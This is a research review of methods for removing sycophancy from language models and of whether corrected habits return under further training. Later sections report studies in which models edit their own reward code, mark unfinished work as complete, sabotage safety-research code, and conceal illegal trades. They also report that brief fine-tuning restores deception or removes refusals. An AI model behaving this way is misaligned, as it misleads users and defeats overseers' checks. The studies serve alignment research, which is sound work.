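In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of a model that make it give in, then trained only those. They ran Llama-2 chat models and Mistral-7B on a prompt in which the user doubts an answer and a matching prompt in which the user accepts it. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the second run into the first and measured how much this lowered the score for an apology.

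Only about 4% of the heads had a noticeable effect. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama model, disabling the most influential heads one after another cut the rate of apologies from 100% to 18%.

"Pinpoint tuning" trained the top 64 heads of this model and froze everything else. In the training examples, the model defended its answer when it was right and revised it when it was wrong, so the examples didn't teach it to dismiss every objection. The table shows the share of correct answers the model kept after a challenge, two tests of general ability (StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no reasoning questions), and the KL divergence from the original model on ordinary web text.

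| Part trained, Llama-2-13B Chat | Correct answers kept | GSM8K | StrategyQA | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 33.9% | 64.2% | 0 |
| All weights | 84.1% | 25.3% | 60.9% | 0.048 |
| 64 selected heads | 86.7% | 35.5% | 65.3% | 0.003 |
| 64 random heads | 74.1% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| LoRA on the whole network | 79.7% | 37.9% | 66.0% | Not reported |
| LoRA on the selected heads | 86.2% | 36.9% | 66.7% | Not reported |

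Pinpoint tuning reduced sycophancy slightly more than full training and did much less damage to the model's other abilities. The difference in damage was even larger in other models. Full training cut Mistral-7B's StrategyQA score from 65.8% to 8.2%, while pinpoint tuning raised it to 66.7%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the fully trained model had probably stopped answering in the expected format.

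The table is weaker evidence that sycophancy is located in those 64 heads. Training 64 random heads produced 81% as much improvement, though the results varied more between runs. LoRA on the whole network also preserved general ability. Much of the protection for old abilities therefore seems to come from changing the model less, with a smaller benefit from the choice of heads.

The correction hardly transferred to another form of sycophancy. When users stated an opinion about language research, philosophy or politics in their questions, pinpoint tuning lowered the model's agreement with them from 83.5% to 81.3%, and full training lowered it to 80.7%. Chen and colleagues describe this as somewhat better than the original model, but the change would be of little use to a developer worried about political flattery.

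### Neurons and single matrices

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, trained only the roughly 3% of MLP neurons that best predicted sycophancy in two Gemma-2 models. They identified these neurons with a probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The training loss included a KL term to keep each model's outputs close to the original's.

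The table shows how often each model chose the answer that matched the user's stated view, before and after this training.

| Questions about | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Language research | 91.3% → 50.0% | 98.6% → 83.4% |
| Philosophy | 90.4% → 50.2% | 98.7% → 60.8% |
| Politics | 50.2% → 79.6% | 74.2% → 86.1% |

Both models became more sycophantic about politics, and both scored slightly worse on a test of whether they accept a user's delusions. These results are hard to reconcile with O'Brien and colleagues' claim that the method matches or exceeds the state of the art on all three sets of questions.

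The smaller model's two improved scores, 50.0% and 50.2%, also call for caution. A model that always picks option A will score 50% if the matching answer is A and B equally often, so these scores could mean that the model had stopped processing the questions properly. O'Brien and colleagues report no benchmark of general ability that could rule this out, and they warn that training just a few neurons can easily go too far and cause catastrophic forgetting.

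A 2026 workshop paper makes a stronger claim about location. Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, reports that in ten of eleven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, sycophancy depends mainly on one weight matrix in one MLP. The method uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{T}$$

Each part detects one input direction $v_i$ and writes one output direction $u_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. Shrinking the strongest part weakens the matrix's response to the input direction it amplifies most. For example, if $\sigma_1$ is 10 and the edit shrinks it by 30%, an input of length 1 along $v_1$ produces an output of length 7 instead of 10. The edit requires no training and no examples of sycophancy.

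A companion paper, Noël's *Belief Without Justification*, reports that shrinking the strongest part lowered sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points and amplifying it raised sycophancy by 18 points on neutral inputs. The edit failed on the eleventh model, Mistral-7B-v0.3, where the behaviour seems to be spread over many parts of the spectrum. Noël had predicted this failure from the weights.

The effect on other abilities depends on how strongly the matrix is compressed. In Gemma-4-E2B-it, a small Google model, the edit reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning, but stronger compression caused abrupt losses of capability. Noël derives a limit on safe compression from the matrix's spectrum. Some loss is to be expected because the strongest part of a matrix probably affects more than the model's tendency to agree. The sycophancy test made models choose between fixed answers, so a model that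 had become erratic could look less sycophantic.

Other evidence favours correcting the attention heads. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) describes probes trained to detect sycophancy in Gemma-3 and Llama-3.2. In Gemma-3, probes were 99.6% accurate on the residual stream and 97.3% on the MLPs, but the researchers consider a small set of heads in the middle layers a more precise target for correction.

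These findings may be compatible, because a behaviour can be easy to change in several places. A correction in a head or an MLP can offset a signal that another part of the model wrote to the residual stream. The success of random heads in Chen and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation. An intervention that works at one location is therefore weak evidence that the habit is stored only there.

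### Steering after training

Activation steering, the use of steering vectors, leaves the weights alone but needs a suitable direction. In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors, which automate the search for one. For sycophancy, the procedure is:

1. A language model turns a description of the trait into opposing instructions, such as one to please the user and one to be accurate even if the user disagrees.
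2. The model under study answers the same questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. The researchers average its residual stream at a chosen layer over the tokens of each set of answers, and subtract one average from the other.

This gives the persona vector and the steering rule:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{sycophantic}} - \bar h_{\text{honest}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ makes the model more sycophantic, and a negative one makes it less so. The vector can also be used to detect sycophancy, since a new answer whose activations point further along $v$ is probably more sycophantic. Lambert suggests that persona steering could correct unwanted shifts caused by fine-tuning.

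The basic method subtracts the same amount from every token, unlike the corrective block above. Subtracting 4 along $d$ reduces a component of 4 to zero, but it also moves the component for an ordinary maths question from zero to −4, a value the later layers may rarely have received in training. The Anthropic researchers found that steering against a persona vector after training could lower MMLU scores.

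How much general ability a model loses depends on the steering method. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares three methods for making models more honest or compassionate. One lowered scores on MMLU and two tests of written answers even at its normal strength, while another largely preserved them. The third preserved general ability on Qwen but not on Llama when the target was honesty. In Llama, neutral text lay near or beyond the boundary between honest and dishonest activations, so the method altered text that needed no correction. A sycophancy vector could have the same problem, though these experiments didn't test for sycophancy.

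It also seems easier to steer a model towards sycophancy than away from it. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find a sycophancy direction in three Qwen3.5 base models. In the 2-billion-parameter model, adding the direction turned 87.7% of initially independent answers sycophantic. Subtracting it with equal strength turned only 57.4% of initially sycophantic answers independent. This fits Jain and colleagues' finding that adding a direction has a larger effect than removing it.

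### Steering during training

A developer who has to fine-tune on data that may contain flattery can also add the sycophancy vector during training and remove it afterwards to prevent sycophancy. Because the vector already supplies the sycophancy during training, training changes the weights less towards it.

Suppose a model needs a component of 4 along the "agree" direction to reproduce the training answers and currently has a component of 1. Ordinary training changes the weights to supply the other 3. If the vector supplies those 3, training doesn't need to raise the model's own component, which is still 1 when the developer removes the vector. If the vector is −2 instead, training has to raise the model's own component to 6, so the model is more sycophantic without the vector than it would be after ordinary training. Inoculation prompting relies on a similar effect but uses an instruction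 in the prompt.

Wang and colleagues tested this by training the three models on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary ones. At the same injection strength, the 35-billion-parameter model's final sycophancy rate was about 33% with the vector and 86% with ordinary fine-tuning, a difference of 53.5 points. Moderate injections in the opposite direction increased sycophancy, as expected if the explanation is correct.

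Random directions had little effect on the smallest model. In the largest, strong injections of random directions sometimes reduced sycophancy as much as the chosen direction did, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the training in general. The chosen direction worked better when both were injected at the same low strength. Strong injections could also damage the model's text, in which case a low sycophancy score is weak evidence of improvement.

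Reducing sycophancy did not reliably make the models safer. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43 points, but refusals of plainly harmful requests also fell, by 7.1 points. The benefit was clearer when harmful requests came with praise, trust or disappointment meant to pressure the model. Ordinary training on sycophantic answers had cut the largest model's refusals of such requests by 27.7 points. A selected version trained with the vector regained 26.4 of those points.

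The Anthropic researchers reported that steering during training lowered MMLU scores less than steering afterwards. But steering during training limits what a model learns from new data, while steering afterwards can suppress a habit the model already has. Wang and colleagues note that their method does not necessarily reduce sycophancy below the base model's level.

Experiments also often apply the two methods to different models. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) adds the vector while fine-tuning on sycophantic data, but subtracts it from the original instruction-tuned model, which was not trained on those data. This isolates the effect of the vector, but it doesn't show which method would work better for a model that fine-tuning has already made sycophantic. The study measures MMLU and safety only for steering during training.

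### Removable modules and permanent edits

A developer can keep a correction separate from the model or make it part of the weights. The table compares the options for a model with 32 layers.

| Correction | Extra computation in use | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| One inserted block | About 3% | Remove the block, if the old weights stayed frozen |
| Separate LoRA adapter | Small | Switch it off |
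| Steering vector | One vector addition per token | Stop adding it |
| Merged LoRA, retrained heads or edited matrix | None | Restore a saved copy of the old weights |

Permanent changes need less computation when the model runs, and they work with existing software. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes another way to make them. The developer trains the model towards a behaviour and, separately, towards its opposite, then subtracts the difference between the two sets of weight changes from the model. This subtraction happens once, whereas a persona vector has to be subtracted at every token.

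A removable module makes the correction easier to test, because the developer can run the same prompts with and without it. But anyone else who has the weights can also switch the module off, and the flattery then returns. A module is therefore better suited to a company that runs its own model than to one that publishes the weights.

A permanent edit is harder to inspect if the developer hasn't published a record of it. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) tested whether a language model could identify a sycophantic model from its weights, without running it. Claude Opus 5.5 received pairs of fine-tuned Gemma 3 models with 270 million parameters each, and picked the sycophantic one in all six runs. Guessing would get all six right one time in 64 if the runs were independent, but they covered only three pairs. In an earlier study by other researchers, GPT-6 Astra failed in all four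 attempts with weights alone, but succeeded on all three pairs when it could also see attention patterns. These results don't establish that an auditor could find a subtle habit in a model hundreds of times larger.

Good test scores can't show whether an edit removed the cause of a behaviour or only compensated for it. Kundu's study gives an example with Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. In the earlier study, GPT-6 Astra traced the looping to one direction in the residual stream and removed that direction from the output weights of two MLPs, which raised the score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. Claude left the direction alone and changed the final step that turns the stream into token scores, for instance by adjusting the score of the word "Wait", and the model's score rose from 6.7% to 58.1%. An edit against sycophancy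 could likewise make an apology less likely without changing how the model weighs a user's objection.

Later fine-tuning can undo a removable module's correction even if the module itself doesn't change. With $k = 0.75$, the corrective block reduces a component of 4 to 1. If later training on flattering conversations makes the old layers write a component of 16, the same block leaves 4, and the model again agrees 95% of the time. The old layers could also learn to signal agreement along a direction the block doesn't read, or the layers above it could learn to produce agreement themselves. These examples follow from how training works, but the experiments above didn't measure how often a bypass occurs. Wang and colleagues say their effect lasts after they remove the vector, but they don't claim it would survive further training.

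Permanent edits are also vulnerable to later training, which can change the edited weights directly. It makes sense to apply either kind of correction after the other fine-tuning is finished and to measure sycophancy again after every later update.

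## Has a corrected habit gone, or is it only suppressed?

In experiments, training a corrected model on a few examples of the old behaviour has usually brought the habit back, even if the model had passed ordinary tests. Training on honest or unrelated data doesn't necessarily bring it back. This second finding matters more to a developer who plans a retrofit, as long as the new training data don't contain flattery.

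### Three tests of removal

The simplest test is to give the corrected model prompts that differ from those in its corrective training in topic, wording, length or kind of task. If the habit appears, it isn't gone, but its absence doesn't prove that it is, because the developer may not have tried the prompts that trigger it.

Researchers can also look for traces of the habit inside the model by training a probe to predict, from the activations at the end of a prompt, whether the model is about to give in. A common score for probes is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random prompt where the model gives in above a random one where it doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

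If a probe can still read a trace of the habit, that doesn't prove that the habit will return, or even that the model uses the information. The corrected behavior may need the same information, since a model has to detect a user's mistake before it can politely correct it. If a probe finds nothing, the information may still be there in a form too complicated for a simple probe to read.

The relearning test measures how little training brings the habit back. It needs a comparison with a model that never had the habit, because any model can be trained to flatter. Fast relearning suggests that a small change in the weights would restore the old behaviour, but it doesn't show that normal use or unrelated training would do so. Slow relearning is evidence only about the training the researchers tried, since other examples or a higher learning rate might work faster.

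An example shows how a trace can speed up relearning. Suppose a model's score for agreeing exceeds its score for holding firm by $wd - 1$, where $d$ measures how strongly the model registers the user's objection and $w$ is the weight that turns this signal into agreement. In a corrected model, $d = 4$ and training has reduced $w$ to zero. In a model that never had the habit, $w$ is also zero but $d$ is only 0.1. Both models agree 27% of the time, so a behavioural test can't distinguish them.

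One training step towards agreeing, with a step size of 0.1, raises $w$ to 0.29 in the corrected model and to 0.007 in the other, because the gradient on $w$ is proportional to $d$. The corrected model then agrees 54% of the time, while the other stays at 27%. A probe could have detected the difference in $d$ before this step. But an honest model may also need a large $d$ to notice objections and answer them.

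### What DPO leaves in place

Some early evidence for suppression comes from work on toxic language. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a much smaller model than today's, less toxic. They first found MLP neurons whose outputs make swear words and insults more likely. DPO lowered the model's toxicity score on provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, but the output weights of these neurons barely changed.

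Small changes throughout the network had shifted the residual stream so that it activated the toxic neurons less. Lee and colleagues could reactivate them and make the model toxic again. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to produce toxic text without removing it.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) corrected part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. They took four untuned models and set the 256 most toxic neurons in each to the activation levels those neurons have after DPO. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. DPO changes nearly all MLP neurons a little. Slightly more than half of them then push less towards toxic text and the rest push more, but the net effect is a reduction in toxicity.

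When the team copied the changes in all the neurons that pushed less towards toxicity after DPO, GPT-2 and Mistral-7B became less toxic than under DPO, while Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B stayed slightly more toxic. An auditor who watched only the most toxic neurons would therefore miss most of what DPO does. The finding that the old weights remain still holds, because the neurons' output weights were again almost identical before and after DPO.

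### Relearning in five steps

The personal blog post *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic* reports a similar result for sycophancy. The blogger first trained Qwen3-8B on 3,236 flattering answers, which raised its overall sycophancy score from 0.256 to 0.467 and the share of correct answers it abandoned when challenged from 26% to 60%. DPO on about 3,000 pairs of honest and flattering answers then lowered the overall score to 0.268 and the share back to 26%.

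The blogger next trained this corrected model and the original Qwen3-8B on the same flattering data with the same settings. The "sycophancy gap" measures how much a user's wrong suggestion changes a model's answers. The corrected model's gap was 0.280 after five steps, while the original's had reached only 0.255 after 50.

On the blog's full evaluation, the two models had nearly the same gap before relearning (0.099 and 0.088), so the corrected model's behaviour gave it almost no head start. However, it had already trained on flattering answers, and it may have relearned the habit faster partly because it had memorized some of them. The experiment covers one model with a habit the blogger had recently installed. Sycophancy that a model picks up over months of ordinary training could be easier or harder to bring back.

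### When a clear trace is harmless

*The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace*, by the same blogger, compares four ways of correcting the sycophantic model. SimPO and IPO are related to DPO, and GRPO is the reinforcement-learning method described earlier. The last column shows how well a probe trained on the sycophantic model predicts sycophancy in the corrected model, measured by AUROC averaged over all layers.

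| Correction | Overall sycophancy | Old probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.467 | Not applicable |
| DPO | 0.268 | 0.784 |
| IPO | 0.281 | 0.538 |
| SimPO | 0.176 | 0.676 |
| GRPO | 0.169 | 0.665 |

The DPO and IPO models behave about equally well, but the old probe works on the DPO model and hardly beats guessing on the IPO model. A new probe trained on the IPO model predicted its sycophancy with an average AUROC of 0.931, so the information was still there in a different form. Someone who relied on the old probe alone would have missed this and concluded that IPO had removed the habit.

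*My Best Alignment Fix Didn't Remove Sycophancy*, a later post, describes the opposite case. Its least sycophantic model, which scored 0.166, was trained with DPO on answers that a larger model had revised according to written principles. A newly trained probe reached 0.877 at this model's best layer, compared with 0.853 on the model trained to flatter. The blogger thinks the correction sharpened the model's distinction between honesty and flattery and taught it to choose honesty.

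The probe results are also unstable. The old probe scored 0.677 on the DPO model in the first post and 0.784 in a later one. For GRPO, one analysis found a readable trace in 7 of 36 layers and another in 32. The old probe reached 0.661 on the original Qwen3-8B, so it partly detects something that existed before the flattery training. The blogger points out that none of these tests shows whether a model uses the information when it answers. We can't use these results to rank the four methods by how thoroughly they remove sycophancy.

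### Unlearning that resists relearning

Unlearning is training meant to remove specific knowledge or behaviour while keeping everything else. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) presents an unlearning method designed to withstand relearning and tests it on five targets, including sycophancy.

The RepSelect paper argues that most unlearning is easy to reverse because it changes the same directions in the weights that relearning changes. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers ranked directions by how much the activations varied along them on text about biological hazards. The top 50 directions also carried 36% of the variation on ordinary biology text, so they mostly encode content that harmless text needs too. Relearning put 34% of its measured update into these directions, compared with 33% to 41% for four existing unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect.

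RepSelect first trains a temporary LoRA to bring out the unwanted behaviour, so that the gradient for unlearning can target it. It then shrinks the strongest directions in that gradient before changing the model. For a vector $a$ taken from the gradient, this gives

$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\Big)\langle a, v_i\rangle\, v_i$$

where $v_i$ is one of the $k$ strongest directions, $\lambda_i$ is its strength, and $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of those strengths. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest keeps a tenth of its component. Common content therefore changes little, and most of the update goes into directions specific to the unwanted behaviour.

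For sycophancy, the researchers made the model unlearn 250 flattering answers, then tried to restore the habit by training it for ten passes on 250 others. They measured the probability the model assigned to each token of a third set of flattering answers. In all 15 combinations of model and target, the reduction in this probability that remained after relearning was at least four times as large with RepSelect as with the best of five older methods.

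That comparison can make a modest reduction look impressive, because the older methods often achieved almost nothing. For answers that encourage animal abuse, another of the five targets, relearning raised Llama's probability per token from 0.128 to 0.178 after RepSelect. Sondej and colleagues cite a reduction of about 13% per token for this target and note that such reductions multiply, so 0.1% of the original probability would remain over 50 tokens.

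But that is the probability of one exact answer, and a model can flatter people in many other words, so the experiments don't show how often a model would flatter a user after relearning. Sondej and colleagues also tried other ways of restoring behaviour, such as putting examples in the prompt or training on harmless text, but not for sycophancy. The RepSelect results are promising evidence that an edit can last longer, but it's too early to say the method removes sycophancy.

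### Unlearning the link between pressure and deception

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, measured behaviour more directly. They count an answer as deceptive if the model asserts something it doesn't hold to be true. A deceptive model still needs the facts, so they tried to make it unlearn only the link between social pressure and a false answer.

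Each item in Tang and Khanna's data pairs the same question with and without pressure. In most cases, the pressure is a system prompt that tells the assistant to agree with the user, and a user who states a wrong answer. An item goes into the training set only if the model answers correctly without the pressure and falsely with it. They compared several ways of training on these pairs, using two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models.

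One method, counterfactual distillation, trains the model to respond under pressure the same way it does without pressure. Deception on new questions fell from 66.6% to 0.7% in QwQ and from 50.4% to 2.5% in a distilled version of DeepSeek R1. GSM8K and MMLU scores stayed about the same. But the models had also learned to ignore their system prompts. When the system prompt included an instruction to keep a harmless secret, such as a surprise party, each model kept only 2 of 30 secrets, down from 27 and 28 before training.

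The paper's preferred method, PACT, keeps the honest answer as the target but adds a short passage at the start of the reasoning in which the model acknowledges the pressure and decides not to let it change the answer. It also trains on the original model's responses to legitimate system prompts. Deception fell to 1.0% and 2.5%, and the models kept 28 and 25 of the 30 secrets. This is another reason to be careful with probes, because a model that never registers pressure may leave less for a probe to detect but can also be a worse assistant.

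Both methods failed the relearning test. The table shows the percentage of answers in which an automatic check found the user's false claim. An audit of the relearned answers put the true rates lower, at 52% to 69%.

| Model and method | Before correction | After correction | After 10 deceptive examples | After 100 honest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, counterfactual distillation | 71.1 | 1.1 | 65.2 | 2.2 |
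| QwQ, PACT | 71.1 | 2.9 | 59.3 | Not tested |
| R1, counterfactual distillation | 63.1 | 4.9 | 82.5 | 5.8 |
| R1, PACT | 63.1 | 6.8 | 78.6 | Not tested |

The ten examples in the table came from the data used for unlearning, but ten examples about new questions worked as well or better, so remembering particular answers can't explain the whole effect. The same training also made the uncorrected models give in on 44% and 31% of the questions where they had held firm. This suggests that corrected models relearn the habit faster than new models learn it. But the comparison is uneven, because the uncorrected models were least inclined to give in on those questions.

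More encouragingly, the correction was nearly intact after 100 steps of training on the model's own honest answers to related questions. That is a mild test, since honest answers may reinforce the correction. Training on billions of tokens of new text, or on conversations written by a flattering assistant, could have a different effect.

Probes suggest why relearning was so fast. After counterfactual distillation, a simple classifier could still distinguish pressured prompts from neutral ones with 93% to 99% accuracy. But in the late layers, the model's response to pressure had reversed. QwQ's average for pressured prompts moved from +176 to −171 along the direction that separated them from neutral prompts. The corrected model still detects the pressure and then counteracts it, much like a model in which $d$ is large and only $w$ has changed.

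Tang and Khanna made the correction more durable by simulating a relearning attack during training. After ten deceptive examples, the rate was only 4.0% in QwQ and 10.7% in R1. But 25 examples brought it back up to 85.7% in QwQ, and the protected models followed their system prompts less well than before. They haven't yet combined this protection with PACT.

### Corrections that stop at the edge of the training data

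Counterfactual distillation carried over well to similar situations. When users pushed back over three turns, QwQ's rate of giving in fell from 76.6% to 3.0%, and R1's from 53.8% to 10.2%. It carried over less well to different kinds of deception. When a persona in the prompt had a reason to misstate a fact, lying fell by only about half. In a simulated insider-trading task, some versions of the method reduced illegal trades, but none made the models less likely to conceal a trade they had made.

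Correcting reward hacking has the same limits. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained assistants on a series of tasks in which cheating earned reward. The first task rewarded political flattery, and a later one rewarded altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. In a small share of attempts, the models then edited the code that calculated their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. Training the models to stop cheating on the early tasks made this tampering less common but didn't end it.

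Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found a clearer split between contexts. A model that had learned to hack coding tasks in the company's training environments also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging code for safety research. After safety training on chat-style prompts, it behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps with tools. More varied safety training and inoculation prompting both worked better.

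In both studies, the correction covered only some of the situations in which the habit could appear. A developer who corrects sycophancy in short conversations should therefore test the model again in long ones and in agentic work. A good score in chat is weak evidence that a coding agent, for instance, will not report that a user's faulty plan succeeded.

### Can a model return to its base state?

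VentureBeat (2025) reported an attempt to return gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight OpenAI chat model, to its base state, which might seem a more thorough way to remove habits from the later training stages. The developer who tried this told critics that he had recovered the base model's output distribution "with some error", not its weights.

This difference matters because many settings of the weights can produce the same outputs. The two models in the example agree equally often, but they diverge after a single training step. To support a claim that a model has returned to its base state, a researcher would have to show that it learns new behaviour and relearns old behaviour about as fast as the real base model. That comparison requires the real base model, and a researcher who has it could start from it instead.

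Even returning a model perfectly to its state before the later training stages would remove only what those stages added. The base models in the checkpoint study already gave up many correct answers when challenged, though the prompt format may partly explain this. A developer would also have to repeat the post-training.

### Why do refusals wash out while flattery persists?

Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples could make a chat model answer most harmful requests. Sycophancy, however, seems to persist after repeated attempts to remove it. If further training weakens what preference tuning added, it's not obvious why it would weaken refusal of harmful requests but not sycophancy.

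Part of the contradiction disappears if we compare refusal with the correction against flattery, instead of with flattery itself. Developers add both late in training, and both can fail quickly. Refusals failed after 100 harmless examples, and corrections after five or ten steps of training on bad examples. The older behaviour then returned, which was doing what the user asks in the first case and agreeing with what the user says in the second.

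One possible explanation is that further training favours behaviour that pretraining and SFT support well, including agreeableness. Most SFT examples show an assistant giving users what they asked for, and in the checkpoint study SFT sharply increased social sycophancy. Refusals have less support because they appear in fewer examples. The elasticity account would predict something similar, but none of these experiments tested this explanation directly.

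Some of the evidence counts against it. The blog's corrected model learned to flatter far faster than the original Qwen3-8B, although both had the same pretraining and SFT. Support from those stages can't explain the difference, but the corrected model's recent training on flattery can. Tang and Khanna's correction also survived 100 steps of honest training, although this test was too short and too favourable to settle the question.

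The explanation also fits some forms of sycophancy better than others. In the checkpoint study, SFT made all three models less likely to abandon correct answers, but more comforting and less direct. If habits return because SFT supports them, neutral training should bring back excessive comfort more readily than the habit of giving in on facts.

A simpler explanation is that the new data discourage refusals but not flattery. Training on a dataset without refusals, such as Alpaca, makes a model more likely to comply with requests in general, including harmful ones. If the dataset also contains no mistaken users, it doesn't teach the model to correct them. The new data could then explain the difference, regardless of how much pretraining supported each behaviour.

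An experiment could separate the two explanations by training corrected models on plain text with no assistant in it, such as encyclopedia articles, and measuring refusals and sycophancy during training. If both corrections faded at the same rate, or neither faded, that would count against the idea that training favours agreeableness. So would refusals fading just as fast in a model that had seen as many refusals as helpful answers during SFT. The most direct test would filter flattery and easy agreement out of a model's pretraining and SFT data, train the model to flatter, correct it, and then train it on neutral text. The flattery should then return less readily than in an ordinary model. If it returned just as readily, earlier support for agreeableness would not be the reason.
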